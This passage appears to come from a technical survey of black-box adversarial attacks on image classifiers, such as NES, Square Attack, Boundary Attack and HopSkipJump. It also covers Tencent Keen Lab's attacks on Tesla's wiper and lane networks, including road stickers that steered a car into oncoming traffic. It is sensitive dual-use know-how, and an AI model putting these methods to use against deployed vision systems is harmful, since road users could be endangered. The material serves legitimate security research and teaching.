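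Each estimate used 50 queries, enough for 25 patterns and their opposites. Because the space has 268,203 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically only about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, where 1 would be perfect alignment. A step along the estimate therefore raises the score about a hundredth as much as an equally long step along the gradient. But each step needs few queries, and over many steps the random errors partly cancel while the useful parts add up.

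Estimating the gradient from random directions takes fewer queries than finite differences only because the attack works with a very poor estimate. Using 268,203 random directions would take 536,406 queries, the same number as finite differences, and the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient would be only about 0.7.

NES made Inception-v3 output a randomly chosen wrong label for 99.2 per cent of 1,000 ImageNet photographs while changing no pixel value by more than 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps. In a harder version, the attacker sees only the top label and its confidence. The search starts from a photograph of the target category and gradually blends in the original image, keeping the target label ranked first throughout. This succeeded on 93.6 per cent of images, with a median of 49,624 queries.

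Ilyas and colleagues also used that version against Google's commercial image-recognition service, which returned lists of labels of varying length, with scores that were not probabilities. The service labelled a photograph of skiers "dog", with a score of 91 per cent, after they changed each pixel by up to 0.1. The demonstration used only one picture, so it gives no success rate for the service.

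### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) makes random changes to the input instead of estimating a gradient. It keeps a change if the margin of the correct label falls and discards it otherwise.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering a colour channel by ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, set the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε at random.
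3. Query the model, and keep the square if the correct label's lead over its strongest rival has shrunk.
4. Repeat with new squares, making them smaller as the search goes on, until the label changes.

Each attempt takes one query. The first squares each cover 5 per cent of the image, or 67 by 67 pixels on Inception-v3's input. Nearly every value in the perturbation stays at the limit of +ε or −ε, as in the optimal L-infinity perturbation for a linear classifier.

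With ε = 0.05 and any wrong label counting as success, the attack needed an average of 197 queries on Inception-v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16, all ImageNet networks. It failed on at most 0.3 per cent of images within the limit of 10,000 queries. The median on VGG-16 was one query, so the stripes alone flipped at least half of the images on which the attack succeeded. On Inception-v3, the L2 version needed an average of 1,100 queries and failed on 7.1 per cent of images.

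These counts can't be compared directly with the 11,550 for NES, because that attack aimed for one particular label out of 1,000, which is much harder than reaching any wrong label. Under the same conditions as Square Attack, the next best method on ResNet-50 needed an average of 129 queries.

Much of the attack's efficiency comes from the square shape of its changes. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels scattered at random, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339. They attribute this to the small filters that these networks first apply to every part of the image. A filter's output can change most when all the pixels in its window change, and for a given number of pixels, a square contains the most complete windows. With 36 pixels and windows of 3 by 3, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 of them, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2 by 18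 strip contains none. A uniform square would have little effect on a linear classifier whose weights change sign at random from pixel to pixel, because its contributions would mostly cancel, but it evidently does affect real networks.

The search compares only scores, so a misleading gradient can't misdirect it. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier that had been adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations, attacking it with L2 perturbations of up to 2. PGD with 100 random restarts reduced accuracy to 59.8 per cent, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 16.7 per cent.

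### Changing a single pixel

An attacker can also reduce the search to very few dimensions by limiting what may change. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes an attack that changes a single pixel, so five numbers specify the whole perturbation: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. A gradient is of limited use here because it describes the effect of small changes, and the attack may replace the pixel's colour completely.

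The attack uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidates over many generations. It starts with 400 random candidates and makes a new one for each by the rule

child = a + 0.5 · (b − c),

where a, b and c are randomly chosen members of the population. (Su and colleagues print a plus sign inside the bracket, but the standard method subtracts.) If their horizontal positions are 10, 20 and 14, for example, the child's is 13. The model scores each child, which replaces its parent if its score is better. As the candidates become more alike, the differences between them shrink and the search narrows by itself.

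Each generation takes 400 queries and the attack runs for at most 100 generations, so it can use about 40,000 queries. On average, it needed between 12,400 and 20,000 on three CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 on AlexNet with ImageNet photographs.

The best-known success rates, between 64 and 73 per cent on CIFAR-10, overstate how often changing one pixel is enough. They come from a version of the dataset that includes blurred, rotated and noisy images, and they count images that the network already misclassified. The attack succeeded on 23 to 35 per cent of correctly classified images from the original dataset, and on 16 per cent of images against AlexNet. In the linear example with 10,000 pixels, even the less confident image needed at least 50 changed pixels. A single pixel can change the classification only if the image is very close to the boundary or the network gives that pixel unusual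 influence.

Differential evolution suits perturbations with only a few parameters, such as the position and brightness of a mark. Genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation also improve a population of candidates, and researchers have used both against camera systems in cars. Jing and colleagues compared five such heuristics on Tesla's lane detector.

### Walking along the boundary with only a label

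An attacker who can see only the classifier's label gets no guidance by starting from the original image, because almost every small change leaves the label the same. Attackers therefore usually start from an image that is already misclassified but looks nothing like the original, and move it towards the original while keeping the wrong label.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced this approach with the Boundary Attack.

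1. Start from random noise that the model misclassifies or, if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, from a photograph that has it.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong, and otherwise go back.
5. Repeat until no step towards the original succeeds.

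The attack sets the length of its random sideways steps by how often they succeed. Over a short enough distance the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of the short steps taken close to it should land on the wrong-label side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local curvature, and the attack shortens them.

On ResNet-50, the attack found perturbations about as small as those from the gradient methods of the time. The median squared length of its perturbations was roughly half that of the Carlini-Wagner attack's and a third larger than DeepFool's. But it used about 1,200,000 queries per image, which would take two weeks at one query a second, while Carlini-Wagner used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. An attacker who only needs a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier. In one example with a chosen target label, a person would see only a cat after about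 10,000 queries, while the network still output "dalmatian".

Hiding the gradients doesn't stop the Boundary Attack, because it never uses them. Defensive distillation completely defeated FGSM in the same tests, but the Boundary Attack needed only slightly larger perturbations on a distilled network for handwritten digits than on the ordinary one. Brendel and colleagues also attacked two of Clarifai's commercial models, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the top label. These models were harder to attack than the ImageNet networks, and some of the resulting images had slightly visible noise.

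### HopSkipJump

Most of the Boundary Attack's queries serve mainly to decide whether to keep a step. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, combines the classifier's answers to many queries into an estimate of the boundary's direction.

1. Start from any misclassified image.
2. Find the boundary on the straight line between this image and the original by binary search. Test the midpoint, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat.
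3. From the boundary point, send B random probes a short distance δ away. Record +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct, multiply each probe's direction by its answer, and average the results.
4. Step in the estimated direction, further into the misclassified region. If the label there is correct, try a shorter step.
5. Return to step 2 with the new image.

Step 4 first moves away from the boundary so that the next binary search runs along a different line. The circle example shows why this helps. The original is at (2, 0), every point inside the circle of radius 1 is misclassified, and the smallest perturbation has length 1. Suppose the search starts at (0, 0.5). The line from there to the original crosses the circle at (0.97, 0.26), at a distance of 1.066 from the original. If the estimated direction at that point has no error, it points to the centre of the circle. A step of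 0.5 in that direction leads to (0.48, 0.13), and the line from there to the original crosses the circle at (0.996, 0.085), which reduces the distance to 1.007. Another round reduces it to 1.001.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that these updates converge to a point where the line to the original meets the boundary at a right angle, provided the gradients are exact, the step lengths are suitable and the score is sufficiently smooth. The nearest boundary point has this property, unlike the point where DeepFool stopped on the ellipse. But other points on a curved boundary can have it too, so the perturbation may still be longer than the shortest one that reaches the boundary.

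### Why the probes have to start at the boundary

The estimate works because the classifier's answer varies between probes. At the boundary, about half the probes land on each side, and those that land on the misclassified side have a small component in that direction. Averaging makes this shared component stand out from the random variation. Away from the boundary, every probe gets the same answer, so the average is only noise and gives no useful direction.

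When an image has many pixels, a random probe has a reasonable chance of crossing the decision boundary only if it starts very close to it. Suppose the boundary is flat, the image has 10,000 pixels and each probe has length 1. Most of that length runs parallel to the boundary, and the perpendicular part is typically only about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. About one probe in six crosses the boundary from a starting point 0.01 away, but only about one in 3.5 million does from 0.05 away.

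The attacker therefore has to locate the boundary to within about 0.01. This takes few queries, because each one halves the interval that contains the boundary. If the misclassified starting image is 64 away from the original, 13 queries are enough, since the interval is 0.0156 after 12 and 0.0078 after 13.

Real boundaries also curve, and long probes then give a biased direction. For a boundary point, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that the expected estimate has a cosine with the true gradient of at least

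1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖₂²),

where d is the number of dimensions, L limits how fast the gradient can change and ‖∇S‖₂ is the gradient's length. On the circle, d, L and the gradient's length are all 2, so probes of length 0.1 guarantee a cosine of at least 0.955. Because the error term grows with d², the probes have to become shorter in proportion as the number of pixels rises. Shorter probes require a more precise starting point. With probes a tenth as long, the tolerance in the example falls to 0.001, but the binary search then takes only 16 queries instead of 13.

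The probes take far more queries. With 100 probes on a flat boundary in 10,000 dimensions, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is typically about 0.08. Knowing the exact change in score for each probe would raise it to about 0.10, so yes-or-no answers at the boundary are nearly as informative as scores. The disadvantage of label-only access is that the attacker has to reach the boundary first and return to it after every step.

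### Query counts and later improvements

The table gives the reported counts for attacks on ImageNet networks. "Any" means any wrong label counts as success, and "chosen" means the attacker picked the label in advance. The ZOO figure is the maximum per image, and ZOO succeeded on 89 per cent of images within that limit.

| Method | Access | Network | Wrong label | Perturbation | Queries | Time at one a second |
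|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Score | Inception-v3 | Any | Small L2 | 384,000 | 4.4 days |
| NES | Score | Inception-v3 | Chosen | L-infinity ≤ 0.05 | 11,550 (median) | 3.2 hours |
| Square Attack | Score | Inception-v3 | Any | L-infinity ≤ 0.05 | 197 (average) | 3.3 minutes |
| One-pixel | Score | AlexNet | Any | One pixel | 25,600 (average) | 7.1 hours |
| Boundary Attack | Label | ResNet-50 | Any | Smallest L2 | 1,200,000 (average) | 14 days |
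| NES, label-only | Label | Inception-v3 | Chosen | L-infinity ≤ 0.05 | 2,700,000 (median) | 31 days |

The two NES rows are the closest to a like-for-like comparison, and the label-only attack needed more than 200 times as many queries as the one with access to scores. The label-only attack estimates a score by adding random noise to the image 50 times and counting how often the target label appears. Each gradient estimate needs 50 of these scores, so one step takes 2,500 queries. The attack succeeded on 90 of 100 images.

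HopSkipJump is missing from the table because tests of it generally compare perturbation sizes after a fixed number of queries. *Back in Black* (2021) reports that HopSkipJump did better than the Boundary Attack against several defences in such a comparison on handwritten digits. The same practice makes it hard to say which of the more recent label-only attacks needs the fewest queries, but their designs show how they reduce the number.

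Many of these attacks search over directions instead of images. For a direction v, let g(v) be the distance from the original to the boundary along v. The smallest perturbation lies along the direction with the smallest g(v). The first attack of this kind, Opt, measured g with a binary search each time. *ADBA* (2024) avoids much of this searching by comparing two directions at the same distance from the original. If the image along one direction is misclassified and the image along the other is not, the first direction is better. This comparison takes two queries, while two binary searches like the one above would take 26. If both images are misclassified, or neither is, the attack has to try another distance.

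*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) calls TtBA the most efficient of the attacks that, like HopSkipJump, estimate the boundary's direction. TtBA combines that estimate with the current perturbation's direction and checks the boundary's curvature to avoid getting stuck. But the same paper notes that such attacks still use many queries to make the estimate. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search over directions instead, and *GuidedRay* (2026) addresses how to choose directions when the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

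### How few queries could be enough

Some queries are unavoidable, because a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information. The binary search over a distance of 64 has to distinguish 6,400 intervals of length 0.01. Twelve answers can distinguish only 4,096, so any label-only method needs at least 13 queries to guarantee success.

The same reasoning gives a minimum number of queries an attacker needs to learn a direction. If every combination of signs is equally likely in the linear classifier with 10,000 weights of equal size, finding the smallest L-infinity perturbation takes at least 10,000 yes-or-no answers, because it must match the sign of every weight. If the attacker accepts a perturbation twice as large, only three quarters of the signs need to be right, and the minimum falls to about 1,900. These figures hold only for this linear classifier, the L-infinity norm and label-only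 access. A score can carry many bits, and real networks have structure that an attacker can guess in advance, as the results with squares and coarse grids show.

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, proved a more general lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs to match the best white-box attack. The bound depends on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundaries, which is roughly the number of bits needed to specify which boundary training produced. The attacker has more to learn if training could have produced many very different boundaries. That entropy would be hard to calculate for a network like Inception-v3, so the bound doesn't show how close existing attacks are to the minimum.

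*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) measures the difficulty of an attack by the number of queries that is always enough to attack all n inputs in a set. It notes that theoretical work had concentrated on whether adversarial examples exist, rather than how hard they are to find. Every image could have a small perturbation that flips the network's decision, and the network could still be fairly safe from an attacker who can make only a limited number of queries.

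### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker can avoid most or all queries by obtaining or training a substitute model, running a white-box attack on it, and submitting the resulting images to the real target. This works to the extent that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network also fools another. Szegedy et al. and Goodfellow et al. had observed such transfer between networks with different designs or training data.

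Suppose the substitute and the target are both linear classifiers, and their weights have a cosine of 0.2. The smallest L2 perturbation for the substitute then moves the target's score only a fifth as far as a perfectly aligned perturbation of the same length. To transfer, it must be five times as long as the target's minimum, which may still be too small to notice. An attacker who instead estimated the gradient for a 1280 by 960 greyscale image from random directions would need about 100,000 score queries to reach the same alignment. A moderately similar substitute saves more queries on larger images.

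In tests on CIFAR-10 by Chen and colleagues, attacks through a substitute model were much less successful when they had to produce a chosen wrong label rather than any wrong label. The substitute had the same architecture as the target. FGSM examples made on it produced some wrong label 76 per cent of the time but a chosen one only 11 per cent of the time, and they needed a large change per pixel. Carlini-Wagner examples from the same substitute did worse, at 25 and 5 per cent. ZOO, which queried the target itself, reached 100 and 97 per cent. The substitute's training started from only 150 images, so a better substitute might have narrowed the gap with ZOO.

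Ilyas and colleagues cite an attack on Clarifai, a commercial system, that used several ImageNet networks as substitutes. It needed no queries during the search, but only 18 per cent of the examples with a chosen label transferred. Brendel and colleagues report that examples from a group of substitutes reached success rates of up to 100 per cent on some other networks. An attacker using substitutes usually can't tell in advance how well the examples will transfer, whereas one who queries the target can see from its answers whether the attack has worked.

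An attack can also combine the two approaches. The Biased Boundary Attack, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright describe, draws its random steps partly from a substitute's gradient and partly from smooth noise. It needs far fewer queries when the substitute resembles the target. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) applies the same idea to the search over directions, using a substitute for the initial guess and label queries to the target to correct it.

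## Tesla's rain classifier and lane detector, 2019

In March 2019, Tencent Keen Security Lab, a security research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, which describes attacks on neural networks in a Model S 75 with software version 2018.6.1. Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which can steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The team could send images directly to the Autopilot computer in its own test car and read the networks' outputs, but the lab says the wiper and lane attacks don't require access to the target car's computer.

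### One score for rain

Conventional automatic wipers use an optical sensor that detects raindrops by the change in light reflected from the windscreen. The Model S instead used a fisheye camera and a separate neural network, which outputs the probability of moisture on the windscreen as a score between 0 and 1. Other software combines this score with the driver's sensitivity setting and other conditions to choose a wiper speed. The lab gives 0.25 as an example threshold for the score.

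The team's original image had a rain score of 0.0113, far below that threshold. If the network computes its score with a sigmoid, the image's raw score was −4.47 and the threshold corresponds to a raw score of −1.10, a margin of −3.37.

Tesla had converted the network's arithmetic from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers, and some layers existed only as compiled code, so in practice the team treated the whole network as a black box and relied only on its output scores. For each query, the team had to upload an image to the car and wait at least a second for the score.

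The team tried ZOO and substitute models, but the one-second delay made them impractical because they need too many queries to the car. Taking larger steps did not work well enough. The 8-bit arithmetic may also have hindered ZOO, because a network that rounds its values can return the same score after a tiny change to one pixel. Some other methods of estimating gradients are still feasible with a one-second delay. At that rate, the median NES attack on ImageNet photographs would take about three hours, although the rain classifier might have needed more or fewer queries.

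### How a particle swarm searches

The team chose particle swarm optimisation, which Kennedy and Eberhart, in *Particle Swarm Optimization*, introduced as a general method for optimising nonlinear functions. It grew out of simulations of social behaviour such as the flocking of birds. Each "particle" is a candidate solution, in this case a noise image to add to the camera picture. Its position x is the list of its pixel values, and its velocity v is the change it makes to them in one round. The algorithm also stores p, the best position this particle has had so far, and g, the best position any particle has had. In each round it computes

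v ← w·v + c₁r₁(g − x) + c₂r₂(p − x), then x ← x + v.

The inertia weight w sets how much of the previous movement carries over. The constants c₁ and c₂ set how strongly the two best positions attract the particle, and r₁ and r₂ are new random numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker then queries the model once per particle and updates p and g if any scores improved.

For example, one pixel of a particle has a value of 20, and its last change was +4. The pixel's value is 26 in the particle's own best image and 40 in the swarm's best image. With w = 0.7, c₁ = c₂ = 1.5, r₁ = 0.2 and r₂ = 0.6, the new velocity is 2.8 + 6 + 5.4 = 14.2, where 6 is the pull toward the swarm's best value and 5.4 is the pull toward the particle's own. The pixel moves to 34.2. If the new image is better than the particle's previous best but not the swarm's, and r₁ is 0.5 in the next round, the velocity is 9.94 + 4.35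 = 14.29 and the pixel moves to 48.5, past the swarm's best value of 40. Overshooting lets the swarm test values beyond the best ones it has found. As the particles gather around the same position, the attractions weaken and the steps become shorter.

The update depends on which images scored highest but not on how much higher, so the attacker doesn't need gradients. But the scores have to differ. If the attacker could see only the labels, 50 noise images that all left the wipers off would tie, and the swarm would have no best position to move towards.

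Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *They Might NOT Be Giants*, explain that the method suits an attacker with few queries because a swarm finds a good solution quickly, though it is slow to find the best one. Their own swarm attack, published later that year, succeeded on 99.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 82.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs. To keep the perturbations small, they subtracted a penalty for their size from each particle's score and capped the change to any pixel.

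### The result on the rain classifier

Tencent Keen Security Lab used a swarm of 50 noise images, each the same shape as the camera picture, with starting values below 1,000 on a 16-bit scale. Each round therefore took 50 queries, or at least 50 seconds. The lab says only that the search took "several" rounds. At one query a second, 100 rounds would take about 83 minutes.

The rain score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204 and then levelled off. The team could hardly see any difference between the original and altered images. When it sent the altered image to the Autopilot computer with the automatic wipers on, the wipers started working very fast.

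The search aimed for a high score, not the smallest perturbation. On the sigmoid assumption, it raised the raw score by 5.99, when 3.37 would have reached the threshold. If the raw score rose in proportion to the noise, 56 per cent of the noise would have been enough.

A swarm of 50 may also explore very few directions. If every pixel shares the same random numbers and the particles start at rest, each new noise image is a weighted combination of the original 50. Fawzi and colleagues' result for random directions then implies a perturbation roughly 160 times as long as the minimum for an image of 1280 by 960 pixels. Many implementations avoid this by drawing separate random numbers for each pixel, but the lab does not specify which version it used. Either way, the minimum perturbation for this image was probably much smaller than the noise the team found.

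### From pixels to a television screen

The noise existed only in the image data. Someone outside the car can't set the value of each pixel the camera records, and the rain classifier uses the whole picture because drops can appear anywhere on the windscreen. The team first confined the noise to a patch, and the rain score fell but stayed above the threshold. The team also had trouble reproducing the patch's shape and brightness physically. Adding a norm to the objective to restrict which pixels changed did not work well either.

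The team then ran the search on the car itself. A television displayed a pattern, the fisheye camera filmed it, and the network scored the resulting image. An optimisation algorithm, which the lab does not name, used the score to choose the next pattern. Because the score included the effects of the screen, the lens and the camera, a pattern scored well only if it still worked when filmed. The rise from 0.0113 to 0.8204 comes from the earlier digital test.

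Salt-and-pepper noise, a scatter of black and white pixels, raised the score very little in either grey or colour. The lab suspected that the camera could not resolve such fine detail. Worley noise worked much better. It shades each point by its distance from the nearest of a set of randomly scattered points, which produces a cell-like texture that can resemble stone or water. Displayed on the television, it had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen. The lab suggested that the network relies mainly on texture.

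This error is less strange than the digital one, since a water-like texture has something in common with a wet windscreen. The pattern was a generated texture, although Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked* described it as "images of water".

Tesla replied that drivers would not face a television directly in front of the windscreen, and that the result was not a safety or security issue. It added that the automatic wiper setting was still in beta and that drivers could choose the manual one. The lab argued that screens in ordinary traffic could have the same effect, but described no test of this.

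### Hiding a lane line

The lane detector was harder to analyse because several steps follow the network. One large network handles lane detection along with many other tasks, and one of its outputs is the lane confidence map. Later software blurs the map, searches it for lines, and filters out false detections. The team read the map after the blurring but before the filtering. Its digital tests therefore measured how the pixel scores changed, but not whether the rest of the software would have accepted the result.

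For the hidden-lane attack, the team used several optimisation algorithms to alter a lane line and the area around it. The team constrained the size and shape of the changes and adjusted them for perspective, so they looked more like marks on a road. Strong noise over the left line removed it from the map, as did patches around the line, but weaker noise left the map almost unchanged. When the team put patches on a real road, the car's display showed only the right line.

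These were the smallest changes the team made that hid a line on a real road, and the team still thought a driver would notice them. It concluded that the detector was robust and that unobtrusive markings were unlikely to disable the detector in a moving car. This conclusion depends on how thoroughly the team searched, and the lab does not say how many images it tried or how many queries it made.

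### Inventing a lane line

The team then tried the opposite by adding three tiny squares to a camera image, and the detector reported a lane with high confidence. The lab does not describe any search for the squares' position or size.

For the road test, the team put small stickers on the ground at an intersection. The car was in Autosteer, the Autopilot mode that keeps it in its lane. The software treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on the car's right. Halfway across the intersection, it mistook the line that should have been on the car's left for the right-hand line, and the car drove into the oncoming lane.

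The lab gives no success rate, speed or number of stickers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) states that nobody had yet demonstrated the fake lane "in real driving conditions". The lab did report a test with a moving car, so this is true only if "real driving conditions" means ordinary traffic. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that the stickers were on a stretch of road without an original lane line. This made the attack easier, because the fake line did not have to displace a real one. The same paper describes drawn lines as less effective than optimised road patches but a more severe vulnerability, because they are easier to deploy.

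Several accounts wrongly credit the sticker result to an optimisation algorithm. Cyware's *Security experts fool a Tesla car into driving on wrong lanes* links the fake lane to an algorithm for generating adversarial examples, and MIT Technology Review presents the stickers as "a specially crafted input". The lab's abstract is easy to read this way because it credits an improved optimisation algorithm with producing adversarial examples for both the wipers and lane recognition. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot* reproduces the abstract directly below a description of the sticker test.

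In the body of the lab's paper, however, the particle swarm appears only in the work on the rain classifier, and the changes optimised for the lane detector were meant to hide a line. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* makes a different mistake when it refers to "three stickers over road markings", which confuses three squares in a digital picture with the stickers on a road. The confusion about the particle swarm may have grown after 2021, when Jing and colleagues used one to design road markings for the same car model and software version.

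The lab needed a search to make the rain classifier give a false detection on a nearly unchanged image, but the lane detector gave one in response to three marks that, as far as the lab's account shows, someone drew without a search. The fake lane is therefore better evidence that the detector was very sensitive than that the attack was powerful. A search might have found even less noticeable marks.

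### Why inventing was easier than hiding

The team found it harder to hide a real line than to make the software detect a fake one, even though a real line only has to fail one of the software's tests to be hidden. It suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines. Such training would teach the network to report a complete line from fragments, which would make a real line hard to hide. It might also lead the network to report a line where there were only a few fragments.

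This explanation is plausible but still a conjecture, because the lab did not examine Tesla's training data or compare networks trained with and without damaged lines. A low decision threshold would produce the same asymmetry. A detector must also join separate pieces of paint to recognise ordinary dashed markings, so it could learn this behaviour without many damaged lines in its training data.

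The two tests were also not directly comparable. Hiding a line meant overcoming the large margins that clear paint usually produces, while the team created the fake line at an intersection, where the software had little else to follow. Hiding was harder under these conditions, but the results can't show how much of the difference was due to the network and how much to the location.

The lab also blamed how the car used the detector's output. It found that the car relied only on lane recognition from the cameras to decide how to steer in this test. The lab thought the software should have ignored the fake lane if it recognised that the lane led into oncoming traffic.

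### Tesla's response

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies alongside its summary of the research. On the lane test, Tesla wrote that the researchers had changed the physical environment to make the car behave differently. It did not dispute that the stickers had this effect, but said this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily take over with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so.

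The company was more complimentary about the research itself. A spokesperson told FreightWaves (*Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*) that the findings did not qualify for an award under Tesla's programme for reporting security flaws, but that the work had taken an extraordinary amount of effort and skill. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted "Solid work by Keen, as usual" (The Register, 2019).

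Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, agreed with Tesla and told FreightWaves that the stickers were "more akin to a booby trap" than a software bug. The attack is less likely because someone has to alter the road on purpose. But a detector that reports a lane from three square stickers might also report one from stray paint or debris, though the lab did not test accidental marks.

Tesla's argument about the driver depends on how quickly the car leaves its lane. In *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), a different attack made a car running OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, leave a highway lane within 1.3 seconds, which is shorter than the 2.3 seconds the paper gives as the average driver's reaction time. The Tesla test used a different system at an intersection, and the lab did not report how long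 a driver would have had to react.

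## A fake lane from a thin marking: the 2021 Tesla study

Two years after the sticker test, Jing and colleagues, several from the same Tencent lab, treated the fake-lane attack on the same Tesla software as an optimisation problem. They looked for a marking that a driver would probably overlook but the software would detect as a strong lane.

### Eight numbers in place of a million pixels

Jing and colleagues described the markings by eight quantities: length, width, distance ahead of the camera, distance to one side, brightness added to the road surface, rotation, number of markings and the gap between them. A search over all 1,228,800 pixels of the camera picture would be slow, and nobody could reproduce most of the resulting patterns on a road.

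For each set of values, software drew the marking into the camera picture using the pinhole camera model. In this model, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at the horizontal position F·X/Z + c, where F is the focal length in pixels and c is the centre of the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a strip 1 cm wide and 10 m away is one pixel wide. The software only brightened pixels, because lane paint is usually lighter than the road.

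The team fixed two of the eight quantities during each search, the number of markings and their rotation. The number of markings must be whole, so it is awkward to optimise together with continuous quantities, and the best rotation depends on where the attacker wants the car to go. In the main experiments, the team used one marking with no rotation. A single marking has no gap to a neighbour, so the search covered only five numbers. Estimating a gradient by finite differences would then take 10 queries, compared with about 2.5 million for the full image.

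Restricting the perturbation to a marking works because a lane detector is built to respond to bright stripes. The restriction also rules out almost every possible perturbation, so the best marking may be far larger than the minimum perturbation for the same picture.

### Maximising a ratio

The team scored each marking x by

S(x) = V_lane(x) / V_marking(x).

The numerator is the sum of the lane pixel values in the detector's output, so it grows as the fake lane gets longer or is detected with higher confidence. The denominator is the L1 norm of the perturbation, which is the sum of the brightness increases across all pixels in the marking. For a uniform marking, this equals the number of pixels covered times the increase per pixel.

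Maximising this ratio is different from finding the smallest marking that works. Suppose an attacker can make a marking more or less visible, with these results:

| Visibility of marking | Visibility of lane | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 12 | 3,000 | 250 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 200 |

A minimum-perturbation search would return 10, the least visible marking that produces any lane. A search for the strongest lane would return 20. The ratio is highest at 12, where the marking is slightly more visible than at 10 but produces a much stronger lane. An attacker who maximises the ratio doesn't have to decide in advance how strong the lane must be, but a high ratio doesn't guarantee that the lane is strong enough to steer the car.

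One of the team's tests shows that a less visible marking can have a higher ratio than one that produces a stronger lane. When they narrowed a large marking from 20 cm to 1 cm, the ratio rose about threefold, from 23.9 to 74.8. The number of pixels the marking covered probably fell by a much larger factor. If so, the lane also became weaker, but by a smaller factor than the pixel count.

The denominator is only a rough measure of what a driver would notice. Under the pinhole model, a flat marking twice as far away appears half as wide and about a quarter as tall, so it covers about an eighth of the pixels. It therefore counts as about an eighth as visible, even though the driver is about to get closer to it. The measure also doesn't include the background, although a faint line is easier to see on smooth concrete than on stained asphalt. Jing and colleagues describe their markings as hardly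 noticeable but report no test with drivers.

### The problem with a score of zero

If the detector finds no lane, the score is zero, whether the marking almost produced one or had no effect. Small changes to such a marking usually leave the score at zero, so the estimated gradient is zero too. Jing and colleagues ruled out gradient methods because they could not see inside the model. But estimating a gradient over five parameters takes very few queries, and these zero gradients are a greater obstacle than the lack of access to the model.

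A search that starts from random markings needs at least one of them to produce a lane. If one marking in 50 does so, the chance of at least one success among 30 random markings is 45 per cent. If one in ten does so, the chance is 96 per cent. An over-sensitive detector is fooled by more markings, which also makes it easier to find one that works.

The chosen objective may partly cause the flat region. If faint responses appear in the lane confidence map before the detector reports a lane, the search could use their sum along the desired line as a guide.

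### Five heuristics

The team compared five search methods, which respond to a region of zero scores in different ways.

- Beetle antennae search tests two points on opposite sides of a candidate and moves the candidate towards the higher score. If both points score zero, the candidate stays where it is.
- Simulated annealing makes random moves. It accepts every improvement, and it accepts a loss of Δ points with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. At T = 50, it accepts a loss of 100 points 14 per cent of the time. Where every score is zero, it wanders at random.
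- Artificial bee colony concentrates on the surroundings of high-scoring candidates and abandons places that have stopped improving.
- Particle swarm optimisation, which the lab had used on the rain classifier, draws all the candidates towards the best one so far. A single marking that produces a lane can therefore redirect the whole swarm.
- Beetle swarm optimisation combines the movement rules of beetle antennae search and particle swarm optimisation.

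Each method ran with 30 candidates for 30 rounds. The particle swarm achieved the highest score and the highest average over its ten best markings. The bee colony levelled off sooner but at a much lower score. Jing and colleagues concluded that a search does best when its candidates share information and always move towards higher scores. That fits the problem of the flat region, since a candidate there can use shared information to leave once another has found a lane.

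The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks. The team compared the methods by rounds, but in each round beetle antennae search needs at least two queries per candidate, while the particle swarm needs one. The team also averaged the ten best results to rule out a lucky find, but the ten best markings from one search may be near-copies of each other. Repeating the whole search would be a better check, and the results for one picture suggest that repeats can differ a good deal. With a single unrotated marking on the left, the particle swarm reached 579 in one experiment and 486 in another.

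The team also compared the swarm with a simpler method that starts from a large marking which already produces a lane, then adjusts its width, length and distance one at a time. This avoids the flat region at the start, much as the Boundary Attack does by starting from an image that is already misclassified. The simpler method reached a score of 369 after 1,262 queries, while the swarm reached 450 after 87. The simpler method needed so many queries largely because it tried every distance within a 10-metre range in 1 cm steps. With 10 cm steps for length and distance, it would have needed only 137. The higher score is therefore better evidence than the query count for the swarm, which can adjust all the quantities together.

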